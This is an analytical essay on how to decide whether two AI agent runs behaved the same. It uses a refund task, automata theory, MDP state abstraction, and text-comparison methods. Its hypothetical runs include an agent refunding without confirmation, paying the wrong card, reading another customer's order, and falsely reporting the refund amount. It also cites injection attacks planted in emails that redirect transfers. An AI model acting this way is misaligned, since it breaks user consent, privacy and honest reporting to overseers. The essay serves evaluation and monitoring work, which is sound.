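# Choosing the right abstraction for deciding whether two agent runs behaved the same

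## Agent runs and what it means to call two of them the same

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as looking up records, editing files, sending mail or moving money. A run, also called a trajectory, trace or transcript, is one execution of an agent on one task. Two runs of the same agent on the same task almost never match word for word. Some differences are trivial, such as a reworded greeting, and some are serious, such as a payment to the wrong account. Anyone who says that two runs behaved the same has therefore chosen, knowingly or not, which differences to ignore, and a different choice can reverse the answer.

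The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI, which stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, and Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The choice between these definitions matters little for comparing runs. The boundary between the agent and its surroundings matters more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, counts both the model and the harness as the agent. The harness is the code that passes input to the model, carries out its requests and returns the results. Because an old model can behave differently in a new harness, "agent" below always means the model and harness together.

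### What a run records

At each step of a run, the model reads what has happened so far and writes text, which may include a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to a program, with a tool name and arguments. In get_order(1001), for example, the name is get_order and the only argument is the order number. The harness executes the call, and the model reads the program's result at the next step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step: the model's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and what it observed afterwards.

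Logs from different sources contain much the same material but arrange it differently. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 public runs from 21 benchmarks and converted them to one format, with messages, reasoning, tool calls and observations in sequence and a header for the task and its result. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that typical runs have 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

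Besides its log, a run has an environment state, which is what the world around the agent stores, such as files, database records and sent mail. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, formally separates a world state, which consists of the databases, from a history state, which logs every action, observation and message. Only tool calls that write change the databases, so some facts about a run, such as what the agent read, are recorded only in the history. The two states can also conflict. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the reservation may not exist in the airline's database.

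Finally, the outcome is the result of the task's success check, usually pass or fail. Anthropic instead uses the word for the final environment state. The difference matters because a check may read only a small part of that state, or may also read the conversation.

### Seven runs of one refund task

One small task is the test case for every way of comparing runs. A customer of an online shop wants a refund, and the agent must return $40 for order 1001 to the card that originally paid. The agent has two read-only tools, get_order, which fetches an order, and get_policy, which fetches the shop's rules. A third tool, request_confirmation, shows the customer the planned refund and returns their answer. The fourth, issue_refund, takes an order number, an amount and a card, and moves the money. The customer agrees in all seven runs. The database records the refund but not the confirmation, which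 exists only in the conversation.

| Run | What the agent does | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Calls get_order(1001), get_policy(refunds), request_confirmation(1001), issue_refund(1001, 40, original card), then reports truthfully | Yes; the run to compare with |
| B | Same as A, in different words | Yes |
| C | Same as A, with the first two calls swapped | Yes |
| D | Issues the refund before it asks for confirmation | No |
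| E | Refunds the $40 to another card | No |
| F | Same as A, but also reads order 1002, which belongs to another customer | No |
| G | Makes A's calls, then tells the customer that $60 was refunded | No |

The swap in run C does no harm because neither call changes anything or needs the other's result. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a task seldom has one correct run. Two faithful runs may order independent reads differently, split a sub-goal into more or fewer calls, or reach the same final state by different routes.

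Runs D to G break the kinds of rules that real shops set. The retail policy in the benchmark of Barres and colleagues requires an agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes before any action that updates the database. In run D, the customer says yes only after the money has moved, which is too late to count as permission. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a similar real case, in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

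The same retail policy requires refunds for returned goods to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, which rules out run E. The violation is hard to spot because the call in E looks well formed. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common failure, where a syntactically valid call violates a policy because the policy depends on facts the agent retrieved earlier.

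Run F breaks a third rule, that the agent may serve only one customer per conversation. The harm falls on the owner of order 1002, who takes no part in the conversation, and it comes from a read, which is easy to dismiss. *SABER* (2025) found, on the earlier τ-bench tasks, that each additional deviation in state-changing steps cut the odds of success by 55 to 92 per cent for airline tasks and 87 to 96 per cent for retail tasks. Writes are clearly the place to look first when the concern is a failed task, but the owner of order 1002 is harmed whether or not the task succeeds.

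In run G every tool call is right, but the agent passes 40 to the refund call and writes 60 in its closing message. Neither number is wrong on its own; the harm lies in the mismatch. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) builds its evaluation around such relations between parts of a run, for instance whether the agent's claims about its actions match the calls it made, and whether its statements match the data it retrieved.

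Failures like these are common. Cao and colleagues examined runs of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that τ-bench had scored as successes, and found violations in 27 to 78 per cent of them, depending on the model and the type of task. A language model judged the runs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules far less often than the older ones.

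### Abstractions

Requiring two runs to have identical records before calling them the same is useless in practice. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave 19 tasks to six models, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Fewer than 5 per cent of the final responses matched exactly, even where the sequence of tools was identical. The models are no longer current, but the cause of the variation remains, since a language model normally picks each token partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off wherever the model allowed and still saw variation, which they attribute to sources such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and changing load on the servers.

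Comparing two runs requires a rule that discards part of the record. This rule, called an abstraction, is a function f that maps each run r to a shorter description f(r). Two runs r and s are the same under f if f(r) = f(s). The description might be the list of tool names, the set of changed database records or the single word "pass".

Because the definition rests on equality of descriptions, sameness is an equivalence relation, which means that it has three properties. Every run is the same as itself; if r is the same as s, then s is the same as r; and if r is the same as s and s is the same as t, then r is the same as t. The relation divides all possible runs into non-overlapping classes, one for each description.

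Many published measures of similarity lack the third property. Yagubyan counts the edits needed to turn one run's list of tool names into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose three runs make four calls each, where the second differs from the first in one call and the third differs from the second in one other call. The first and second runs score 0.75, as do the second and third, but the first and third score only 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.75, the first run is the same as the second and the second is the same as the third, but the first is not the same as the third. A cut-off of exactly 1 removes the problem, but it amounts to using the list of tool names as the abstraction, since two runs then count as the same only if their lists are identical. Graded scores are useful for measuring how far apart runs are, but sorting runs into kinds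 requires a further decision.

One abstraction is finer than another, and the other coarser, if it separates every pair of runs that the other separates, and possibly more. Equivalently, the coarser description can be worked out from the finer one alone. Lassiter and Bent describe an agent that handles returns by confirming receipt of the item, restocking it and refunding the customer. A run can be described by how often each type of action occurs or by a list of the actions in order. The ordered list is finer because the counts can be worked out from it, but the order can't be worked out from the counts. The complete record is finer than every other abstraction, and a function that gives every run the same description is coarser than every other.

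Between these extremes, some abstractions cannot be ranked by fineness. Two runs can end with the same message after different changes to the database, or with different messages after the same changes, so neither the final message nor the database changes give a finer description. Keeping both gives an abstraction at least as fine as each one alone. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent combines abstractions in this way. It grades the messages against a rubric, looks up the status of the ticket and the refund, checks for calls such as identity verification, and caps the number of turns. Each grader is an abstraction because it maps a run to a verdict, and the four verdicts together form a finer one.

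An abstraction can be a set of written instructions instead of code. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) gives a language model two customer-service runs and instructions for deciding whether they are equivalent. Runs are equivalent if the same request ends in the same net result for the same records, even if they differ in wording, clarifying questions, the order of tool calls, repeated checks or extra information inspected. The instructions are unusually explicit about what to ignore, but the model's verdicts on separate pairs may not form an equivalence relation. *Divergent Paths* moves further from hand-written rules by learning its descriptions from data, merging many wordings of an action or observation into one shared state.

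### Two ways to be wrong

A missed difference occurs when an abstraction gives two runs the same description even though they differ in a way that matters for safety, as runs A and E do. A false alarm occurs when it gives two runs different descriptions even though the difference is harmless, as it is between A and B. An abstraction preserves a property, such as "the customer agreed before the money moved", if any two runs with the same description either both have the property or both lack it.

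A coarser abstraction merges every pair of runs that a finer one merges, and possibly more. It therefore misses every difference the finer one misses and may miss others, but it raises no false alarms that the finer one doesn't. When neither of two abstractions is finer than the other, this trade-off need not hold, and one may produce fewer errors of both kinds.

Which differences are harmless also depends on the purpose. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* uses its instructions to estimate how certain an agent is, and for that it seems reasonable to disregard any extra information the agent inspected along the way. The same instructions would not suit a privacy audit, because they would disregard the extra information inspected in run F.

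Three groups make these comparisons most often. Testers compare runs from before and after an update to the model, prompt, tools or harness to catch regressions, which are changes for the worse. Anthropic warns that teams without such tests cannot tell real regressions from noise. A test that requires exact wording will fail on one run and pass on the next with nothing changed in between, and these false alarms quickly wear testers down.

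Auditors want to know whether an agent kept to its rules, and for them missing a difference is the worse error. But they cannot simply require identical runs. Rabanser and colleagues note that variation in the order of actions complicates compliance audits. That variation can be as harmless as run C or as serious as run D.

Researchers who study consistency run one agent on the same task many times and measure how much its behavior varies. They are really studying the agent, which *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) treats as a probability distribution from which each run is drawn. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models, in which identical inputs led to between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences on average, depending on the model. These averages count equivalence classes under one particular abstraction. For the same 8,000 runs, a finer abstraction could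 raise the count but never lower it, and a coarser one could lower it but never raise it.

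## When an abstraction keeps the differences that matter for safety

Treat a property P as a yes-or-no question about a run, and write P(r) for the answer for run r. In symbols, an abstraction f preserves P if, for any two runs r₁ and r₂,

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies P(r₁) = P(r₂).

Someone who has only the description f(r) can then work out P(r) in principle, because every run with that description has the same answer. A single pair of runs can show that an abstraction fails the test. If f is the list of tool names, runs A and E have the same description, but A sends the refund to the original card and E doesn't. The list of tool names therefore does not preserve the property "the refund goes to the original card".

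If f preserves P, every finer abstraction g preserves it too. Suppose g(r₁) = g(r₂). Since g separates every pair of runs that f separates, f(r₁) = f(r₂), and then P(r₁) = P(r₂) because f preserves P. However, the added detail can cause false alarms.

Model checking, in which a program tests a simplified model of a system against logical formulas, has a corresponding requirement called strong preservation. Ranzato and Tapparo contrast it with ordinary preservation in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*. Ordinary preservation means that a formula that holds in the model also holds in the real system. Strong preservation adds the converse, so an engineer can conclude that a formula that fails in the model also fails in the system. The test above is two-way in the same sense, since the description is enough to establish either a "yes" or a "no".

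Whether an abstraction passes also depends on which runs can occur. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems by watching them run, describes an observer who sees only part of each execution. The observer knows that a property holds if it holds in every execution compatible with what they saw. In one example system, an invisible error always leads to a visible signal two steps later, so the observer can infer the error. In another, nothing visible follows the error, and faulty and faultless executions look identical. Similarly, if the refund tool rejected every card except the original, no run could break the card rule, and every abstraction would trivially preserve it.

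Two runs can also behave the same and both be unsafe. For example, two runs that each issue the refund before asking get equal descriptions and equal answers. A verdict of "same" is reassuring only if someone has already judged one of them to be safe.

### Four properties of the refund task

Runs D to G each break one of four rules. Each rule relates two pieces of information, often from different places in the record, so a description that keeps only one of them may not show whether the run broke the rule.

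| Property | Run that breaks it | What the description must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: the refund comes only after the customer agrees to it | D | The customer's answer, the refund, and which came first |
| Original card: the refund goes only to the card that paid | E | The card in the refund and the card that paid |
| Own records: the agent reads no other customer's records | F | Which records the agent read and who owns them |
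| Truthful report: what the agent tells the customer about the refund is true | G | The agent's statements and the actual refund |

The retail policy of Barres and colleagues contains the rules that runs D, E and F break. It also bans making up information that neither the user nor the tools provided, which is the closest it comes to requiring a truthful report.

The confirmation and original-card properties are easy to confuse, because a customer's consent may seem to make a refund permissible. Uddin and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which the agent offers to refund $989.70 for a tablet to the customer's Mastercard, and the customer says yes. But the customer had paid with a gift card, so the policy forbids this refund. A description that preserves whether the customer confirmed may not help in checking whether the refund goes to the original card.

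Checking the card requires relating one call to what the agent learned earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. Two runs both call read_inbox, get_transactions and send_money. In the harmless run, the agent sends money to a supplier whose account number appeared in the transaction history. In the other, it sends money to an account number that appeared only in a planted email. The transfer call alone does not show which run is the attack.

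Kekatos and colleagues also measured how much this information helps. They replayed recorded GPT-4o runs through a program that checks logical rules over sequences of events. A rule that flagged every banking transfer caught 79.2 per cent of successful attacks but also flagged 44.0 per cent of harmless runs. When the rule exempted payees that had appeared in earlier account data, it caught 70.0 per cent of the attacks and flagged 24.0 per cent of the harmless runs. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, so the 24.0 per cent figure is rough. Across 700 harmless banking runs from all the models in the benchmark, the exemption removed 75 false alarms.

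Tool calls often don't record the user's confirmation. None of the 26 tools in τ-bench records an approval, but Kekatos and colleagues found that in 1,039 of the benchmark's 1,980 published runs (52.5 per cent), the user gives permission in ordinary text before the agent changes the database. An abstraction that keeps only tool calls discards all of those confirmations. The refund task has a request_confirmation tool, but a run in which the customer answers "no" and the agent pays anyway contains exactly the same calls as run A. The description therefore has to include the tool's result.

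In AgentDojo, each run has a single user message, so the user never gets a turn to approve anything. A rule such as "no risky action without approval" then reduces to "no risky action". Five rules of this form flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks log twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, an approval identifier and the state before and after. They add that an approval field will stay empty if the user has no chance to approve.

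The truthful report is hard to check for a different reason: a verdict can be wrong even when the necessary information is available. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a simple test for agents that answer questions about code: every identifier, file path and number in the answer must appear in some tool output. This test would flag run G if the number 60 appeared in no tool output, but would pass it if the order happened to include a $60 item. It also passes any refusal that contains no identifiers, file paths or numbers. In their experiment the test passed 20.9 per cent of answers, while a language model that judged the same runs passed 6.4 per cent. Both used the same tool outputs and answers, so the gap comes from how they reached a verdict. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that blocks forbidden tool calls, combines both kinds of check, using formal logic for the order and arguments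 of calls and a language model to label content in natural language.

### The confirmation property as a three-state automaton

To check for confirmation, a small finite automaton can replace the whole record. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads a sequence of events. The one below starts in the state "unconfirmed" and responds only to the customer's agreement and the refund. It assumes one order and one planned refund.

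| Current state | Customer agrees | Agent issues refund | Anything else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | Confirmed | Violated | Unconfirmed |
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

In run A, the two lookups leave the automaton in "unconfirmed", the customer's agreement moves it to "confirmed", and the refund leaves it there. In run D, the refund comes while the state is still "unconfirmed", so the automaton moves to "violated", and the customer's later agreement can't undo that. A finished run has the property if the automaton does not end in "violated". Runs E, F and G end in "confirmed" because their faults have nothing to do with confirmation.

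For finished runs, one bit would be enough, because all that matters is whether the run violated the rule, but partial runs need more. Suppose one run has only looked up the order, while in another the customer has also agreed. Neither has broken the rule so far, but if both continue with a refund, the run without agreement breaks it and the other doesn't. A description that merged the two partial runs would correctly record that neither has broken the rule yet, but we couldn't use it to determine whether a refund would.

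The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, turns this observation into a general method. Two partial runs are equivalent for a property if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same verdict. If some continuation gives different verdicts, a description must distinguish them. These equivalence classes are the coarsest description of a partial run that still decides the property however the run continues. The theorem states that a finite automaton can decide the property if and only if there are finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

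The confirmation property has three classes. A refund separates "unconfirmed" from "confirmed", as above, and the empty continuation separates "violated" from both, because the verdict already differs. An automaton that checks this property therefore needs at least three states.

If two partial runs are in the same class, they also remain equivalent after any further event that happens in both. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) use the standard term right-congruence for this property in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*. A program can therefore update the description from its current value and the next event, without rereading the log.

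The number of classes grows quickly when the property involves more data. If the agent handles n orders and each refund needs its own confirmation, the description must record which orders have been confirmed. That makes 2ⁿ possible sets of confirmed orders plus the violated state, or 1,025 classes for ten orders. If there is no limit on the number of orders, no finite automaton can check the property. Kekatos and colleagues therefore write their rules in a logic that can refer to arbitrary objects, which lets them state rules such as "every irreversible action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object".

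The smallest description is useful only if it still decides the whole property. Diekert and colleagues discuss monitors, which are automata that raise an alarm once no continuation can satisfy a rule. The usual definition allows a monitor to miss some violations. In one of their examples, the rule requires a long, specific opening and forbids two b's in a row. A three-state monitor can check only for the two b's, so it misses runs that break only the opening requirement. Diekert and colleagues conclude that the smallest possible monitor is rarely the best one.

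### What state abstractions preserve in decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a closely related problem. A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A policy picks an action in each state, and a state abstraction merges states to make a good policy easier to find. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines each type of state abstraction by a condition that any two merged states must meet. The preservation test likewise sets a condition that any two merged runs must meet.

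*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compared five such conditions. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the main results. The table lists them from the finest condition to the coarsest. Planning here means computing a policy from known rewards and transitions, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

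| Merged states must agree on | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning find one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the value estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

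Planning can go wrong with an abstraction that preserves only the best action, as in the last row, because merged states may share a best action but lead to very different rewards. The planner then cannot account for how good it is to reach each one, and it may choose badly in other states. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world whose states have a horizontal position, a vertical position, a color and a counter. Requiring merged states to share a best action and its value keeps both positions. Requiring them to share only the best action keeps just the horizontal position, and planning with that description gives a suboptimal policy. Merging "unconfirmed" with "confirmed" is a similar mistake, because the two states have the same current answer but differ in what can follow.

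These results concern reward, which limits their use for safety. Suppose the reward in the refund task depends only on whether $40 reaches the right card. Then even the finest condition in the table may merge a state where the agent has read order 1002 with one where it hasn't, because the difference doesn't affect future reward. The abstraction would still work well for planning, but it could not be used to check the own-records property.

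### Text, calls, states and outcomes do not form a ladder

The common abstractions are everything the agent wrote, its tool calls with their arguments, the final environment state, and the outcome. Most steps in this order do not go from a finer abstraction to a coarser one, so choosing an abstraction involves more than deciding how coarse it should be.

Text and calls don't fit the pattern, because neither can be worked out from the other. Runs A and B make the same calls but use different words. Runs A and F make different calls but can use exactly the same words, because the agent need not mention that it looked at order 1002.

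Two runs with the same complete sequence of calls finish in the same state if they start from the same state s₀ and the tools are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the call together determine the next state. If T is the function that gives the next state, the first call c₁ leads to s₁ = T(s₀, c₁), the second to s₂ = T(s₁, c₂), and so on. Different calls can also lead to the same final state, as in A and F, which finish with the same database. Under these conditions, the call sequence is therefore strictly finer than the final state.

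Without a fixed starting state, deterministic tools and a log of everyone's actions, neither the agent's calls nor the final state determines the other. Outside a test environment, these conditions often fail. If an earlier agent has already refunded order 1001, the tool may refuse a second refund, so the same calls end in a different state. A payment service may time out in one run and not in another. Other people may also change the environment. In a telephone-support example from Barres and colleagues, the agent makes one tool call, to look up the customer. The customer then fixes the phone by turning off airplane mode and reseating the SIM card. If the customer had ignored the agent's advice, the agent's calls would have been the same, but the phone would still not work.

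The outcome is coarser than the final state if the success check depends only on that state. Barres and colleagues also allow checks on what the agent communicated, the actions it took, and free-form conditions in natural language, in addition to checks on the environment. Under a check on communication, run A passes and run G fails although their databases are identical, so the outcome contains information that the state lacks.

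So moving from text to final state can add information as well as remove it. The final state shows the wrong card in run E, which the agent's messages may not mention, but it omits the false $60 in run G. How often such gaps matter in practice doesn't follow from the definitions and has to be measured in experiments on final states and trajectories.

### Why the choice depends on named properties

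One reason to choose an abstraction by the properties it preserves is that only the full record preserves every property. Any abstraction that gives two different records, r₁ and r₂, the same description loses at least the property "this record is identical to r₁", which is true of r₁ and false of r₂.

Yagubyan's repeated runs support the second premise, that nearly every pair of runs differs when compared on the full record. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, describe the same obstacle in decision processes, where exact abstractions don't help if no two situations are exactly alike. They instead merge states that are approximately equal. That works for quantities like expected reward, where a small error may matter little. It is less suitable for the original-card property, because a card number with one wrong digit doesn't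 match the original card.

If both premises are right, any abstraction coarse enough to be useful discards some properties. Telling whether it discards the wrong ones requires specifying which properties matter.

The first premise is the easier one to attack, because its proof uses an artificial property. No one cares whether a record is identical to r₁. For a given shop and set of tools, a single, moderately coarse abstraction might preserve every property that anyone would reasonably care about. But to check this, someone has to write down those properties, which is what the argument recommends. The list also changes with the purpose of the comparison.

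Even the full record contains only what the harness logged. Kekatos and colleagues test a rule that an agent may export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. An export 12 hours after consent is allowed, but the same export after 48 hours is a violation. Without timestamps, the two records are identical, and none of the three benchmarks they examined records real times.

Once the properties are written down, the coarsest abstraction that preserves them all is the list of answers. For the refund task, the list is (confirmation, original card, own records, truthful report), which can take at most 16 values. Any abstraction that preserves all four properties must separate two runs whose lists differ, so none can be coarser. Ranzato and Tapparo prove a much more general result for model checking, that there is always a most abstract model that strongly preserves a given language of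 formulas. On the seven runs, the list of answers makes no errors. It gives A, B and C the same description and separates each of D, E, F and G from A. However, it covers only properties of single runs, so it leaves out rates over a set of runs, such as how often an agent asks for confirmation.

If someone has already named the properties and can check them, there seems to be no reason to compare runs. The automaton finds the fault in run D without using run A. Elkoussy and Perez likewise check each run against rules. In their opening example, two runs give the same answer to a question about code, but one searches and reads the files while the other makes no retrieval calls. Three rules distinguish them: a search must precede the answer, the agent must read a file, and everything the answer cites must appear in a tool result. The first run satisfies all three and the second breaks all three.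 On their synthetic tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94.4 per cent of the time but passed only 15.3 per cent of the checks on the overall order of its calls.

The objection seems right for properties that someone has named and a program can decide. Auditors who want to know whether the customer agreed first should check that directly. The preservation test still applies, because a checker that reads a stripped-down log can only decide what the log preserves. But comparison is useful when direct checks take a lot of work or are unreliable. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they have not studied what happens when a rule is wrong, and that experts must write the rules for each deployment. Where nobody has written the rules, comparison with a trusted run can partly replace them. Comparison also helps when a crude rule fires on many harmless runs. A tester who has just updated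 an agent can look first at the tasks where the rule fired only before or only after the update.

The opposite objection is that comparison is most needed for harms nobody has named. Existing lists of rules have large gaps. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to 483 recorded attacks from the STAC collection, and 136 ended in an action that none of the rules covered, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar. Elkoussy and Perez say their current constraints don't cover timing, resource use, privacy or coordination between agents. If a description records only the answers to known questions, it will be the same for two runs that differ only in a harm no question covers.

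To catch harms that nobody has named, it is sensible to compare runs with a finer abstraction than the known properties require and have people look at the differences. If nobody at the shop had thought about agents reading other customers' orders, comparing the records each run read would still show that run F read order 1002 and run A did not, and someone might ask why. Comparing final databases would not show this difference, however many runs the shop examined. People can therefore find an unnamed harm this way only if the abstraction keeps the relevant information, so whoever chooses the abstraction still has to guess what might matter. The guess can be much vaguer than a formal property, and here "what the agent read" is enough. Comparing what agents read also produces more false alarms, since many of the differences are harmless.

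Testers can limit the damage from a bad guess by storing the full record and applying abstractions only when they compare runs. Once someone notices the problem in run F, they can add the own-records property to the list and check every earlier run for it, if the logs still show what the agent read.

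## Comparing what the agent wrote

Text is the part of a run that customers and developers actually read, so it is a natural place to start a comparison. Suppose that runs A, B and G of the refund task end with these messages:

| Run | Closing message |
|---|---|
| A | I have refunded the $40 for order 1001 to your original card. |
| B | We've sent $40 for order 1001 back to the card you used. |
| G | I have refunded the $60 for order 1001 to your original card. |

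In all three runs, $40 went back to the original card. A good comparison would call B the same as A and call G different.

### Exact match

Exact match uses the text itself as the description, so two runs are the same only if every character agrees. It correctly separates G from A, but it also separates B from A and doesn't show which difference is serious. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic problem for tests borrowed from ordinary software, which check that the actual output equals an expected one.

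Rabanser and colleagues still saw variation at temperature zero, a setting that removes chance from the choice of each token by making the model always pick the most probable one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Each token depends on the text before it, so a small difference like this can change the rest of the answer.

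The two causes that Rabanser and colleagues suggested, rounding and server load, work together. Computers round decimal arithmetic, so the order in which they add and subtract numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has real alternatives.

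When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same kind of change for SGLang, a program for serving models. Above temperature zero, identical answers also require using the same seed for the random number generator, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

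Even perfect repeatability helps only when the input and the model stay exactly the same. The wording can change if a tool returns a new timestamp, or if a tester edits the prompt or switches models. Testers usually compare runs because they have just changed the prompt or the model, so exact match is least useful for the comparisons they most need to make.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text s into a vector e(s), a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

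cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is that two texts match if the cosine of their embeddings is at least some threshold τ. Like other rules that apply a cut-off to a graded score, this one may not define an equivalence relation.

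A simplified embedding shows why changing one number barely affects the score. In this embedding, every word has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and each message is the sum of its words' directions. Each of the three messages has 12 different words, counting "$40" as a word, so the cosine of two messages is the number of words they share divided by 12. A and G share 11 words, so their cosine is 0.92, while A and B share 7, so theirs is 0.58. Any threshold low enough to accept the harmless message B therefore also accepts the false message G.

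Real embedding models take meaning and context into account, which brings B closer to A. But this can also bring G closer, because 40 and 60 occur in similar contexts. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed guard that was supposed to raise an alarm when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning, using a cosine threshold of 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. One that scored 0.96 changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness.

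Raising the threshold would not have fixed the guard. Frias paired rewrites that changed a quantity with faithful rewrites and checked which the guard scored as further from the original. The rewrite with the changed quantity scored as further in only 7 to 16 per cent of pairs, depending on the test set, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A faithful rewrite often replaces most of the words, so it can score as further from the original than one that changes a quantity by replacing a single word.

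Some embedding models do better. When Frias compared reversed instructions with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best models ranked 79 to 90 per cent of pairings correctly. In practice, though, harmless rewordings tend to share fewer words with the original than harmful edits do, and the guard did no better than chance on new examples when it used one of those two models. The test sets were small and came from a single project, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

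In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how well embeddings capture numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns more than 15 per cent of a company, each with two answers that differ only in a number. The question's embedding should be closer to the embedding of the answer that fits. Across 13 models and all number formats, it was closer in 54 per cent of cases, and in 52.5 per cent for two-digit whole numbers such as 40 and 60. This task matches answers to questions and doesn't compare two answers directly, but the results suggest that these embeddings contain little usable information about amounts.

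### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other. In practice, a classifier trained on pairs of sentences estimates the probability of entailment in each direction. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines the rule relative to a question q, so that short answers can be read in context. Writing s ⊨ t for "s entails t", texts s and t are equivalent if

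P(s ⊨ t | q) ≥ τ and P(t ⊨ s | q) ≥ τ.

With a perfect classifier, this rule handles all three messages correctly. A and B entail each other, since both report that $40 for order 1001 was refunded to the card the customer paid with. G entails neither, because it reports a refund of $60.

Entailment has to hold in both directions. Suppose another run ends with "I have issued your refund". Message A entails this one, but this one does not entail A, because it leaves out the amount and the card. A one-way test could accept the vaguer message, while the two-way test rejects it. That may be a false alarm for a simple refund, but an omission can also be the difference that matters, as when an agent doesn't mention that it skipped part of the work.

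Logical entailment is transitive, so the rule would give an equivalence relation if the classifier were perfect. An actual classifier may accept the pairs (s, t) and (t, u) but reject (s, u). The same 2026 paper links every accepted pair and puts all connected texts in one class, so a chain of small changes can join two texts that do not entail each other. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead assigns texts to classes one at a time.

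The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* found that two-way entailment agreed with human groupings on 80 to 89 per cent of pairs, and embeddings on 79 to 82 per cent. But when Frias replaced the cosine score with an entailment classifier, the classifier ranked 83 per cent of pairings correctly on the first set of edits and only 53 per cent on the second, which a separate session had written. Grouping ordinary answers seems easier than spotting a single altered word like the one in run G.

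### A language model as judge

A language model can also read both texts and return a score or verdict. This is the most flexible method because the instructions can specify which differences matter, but the answers depend heavily on those instructions.

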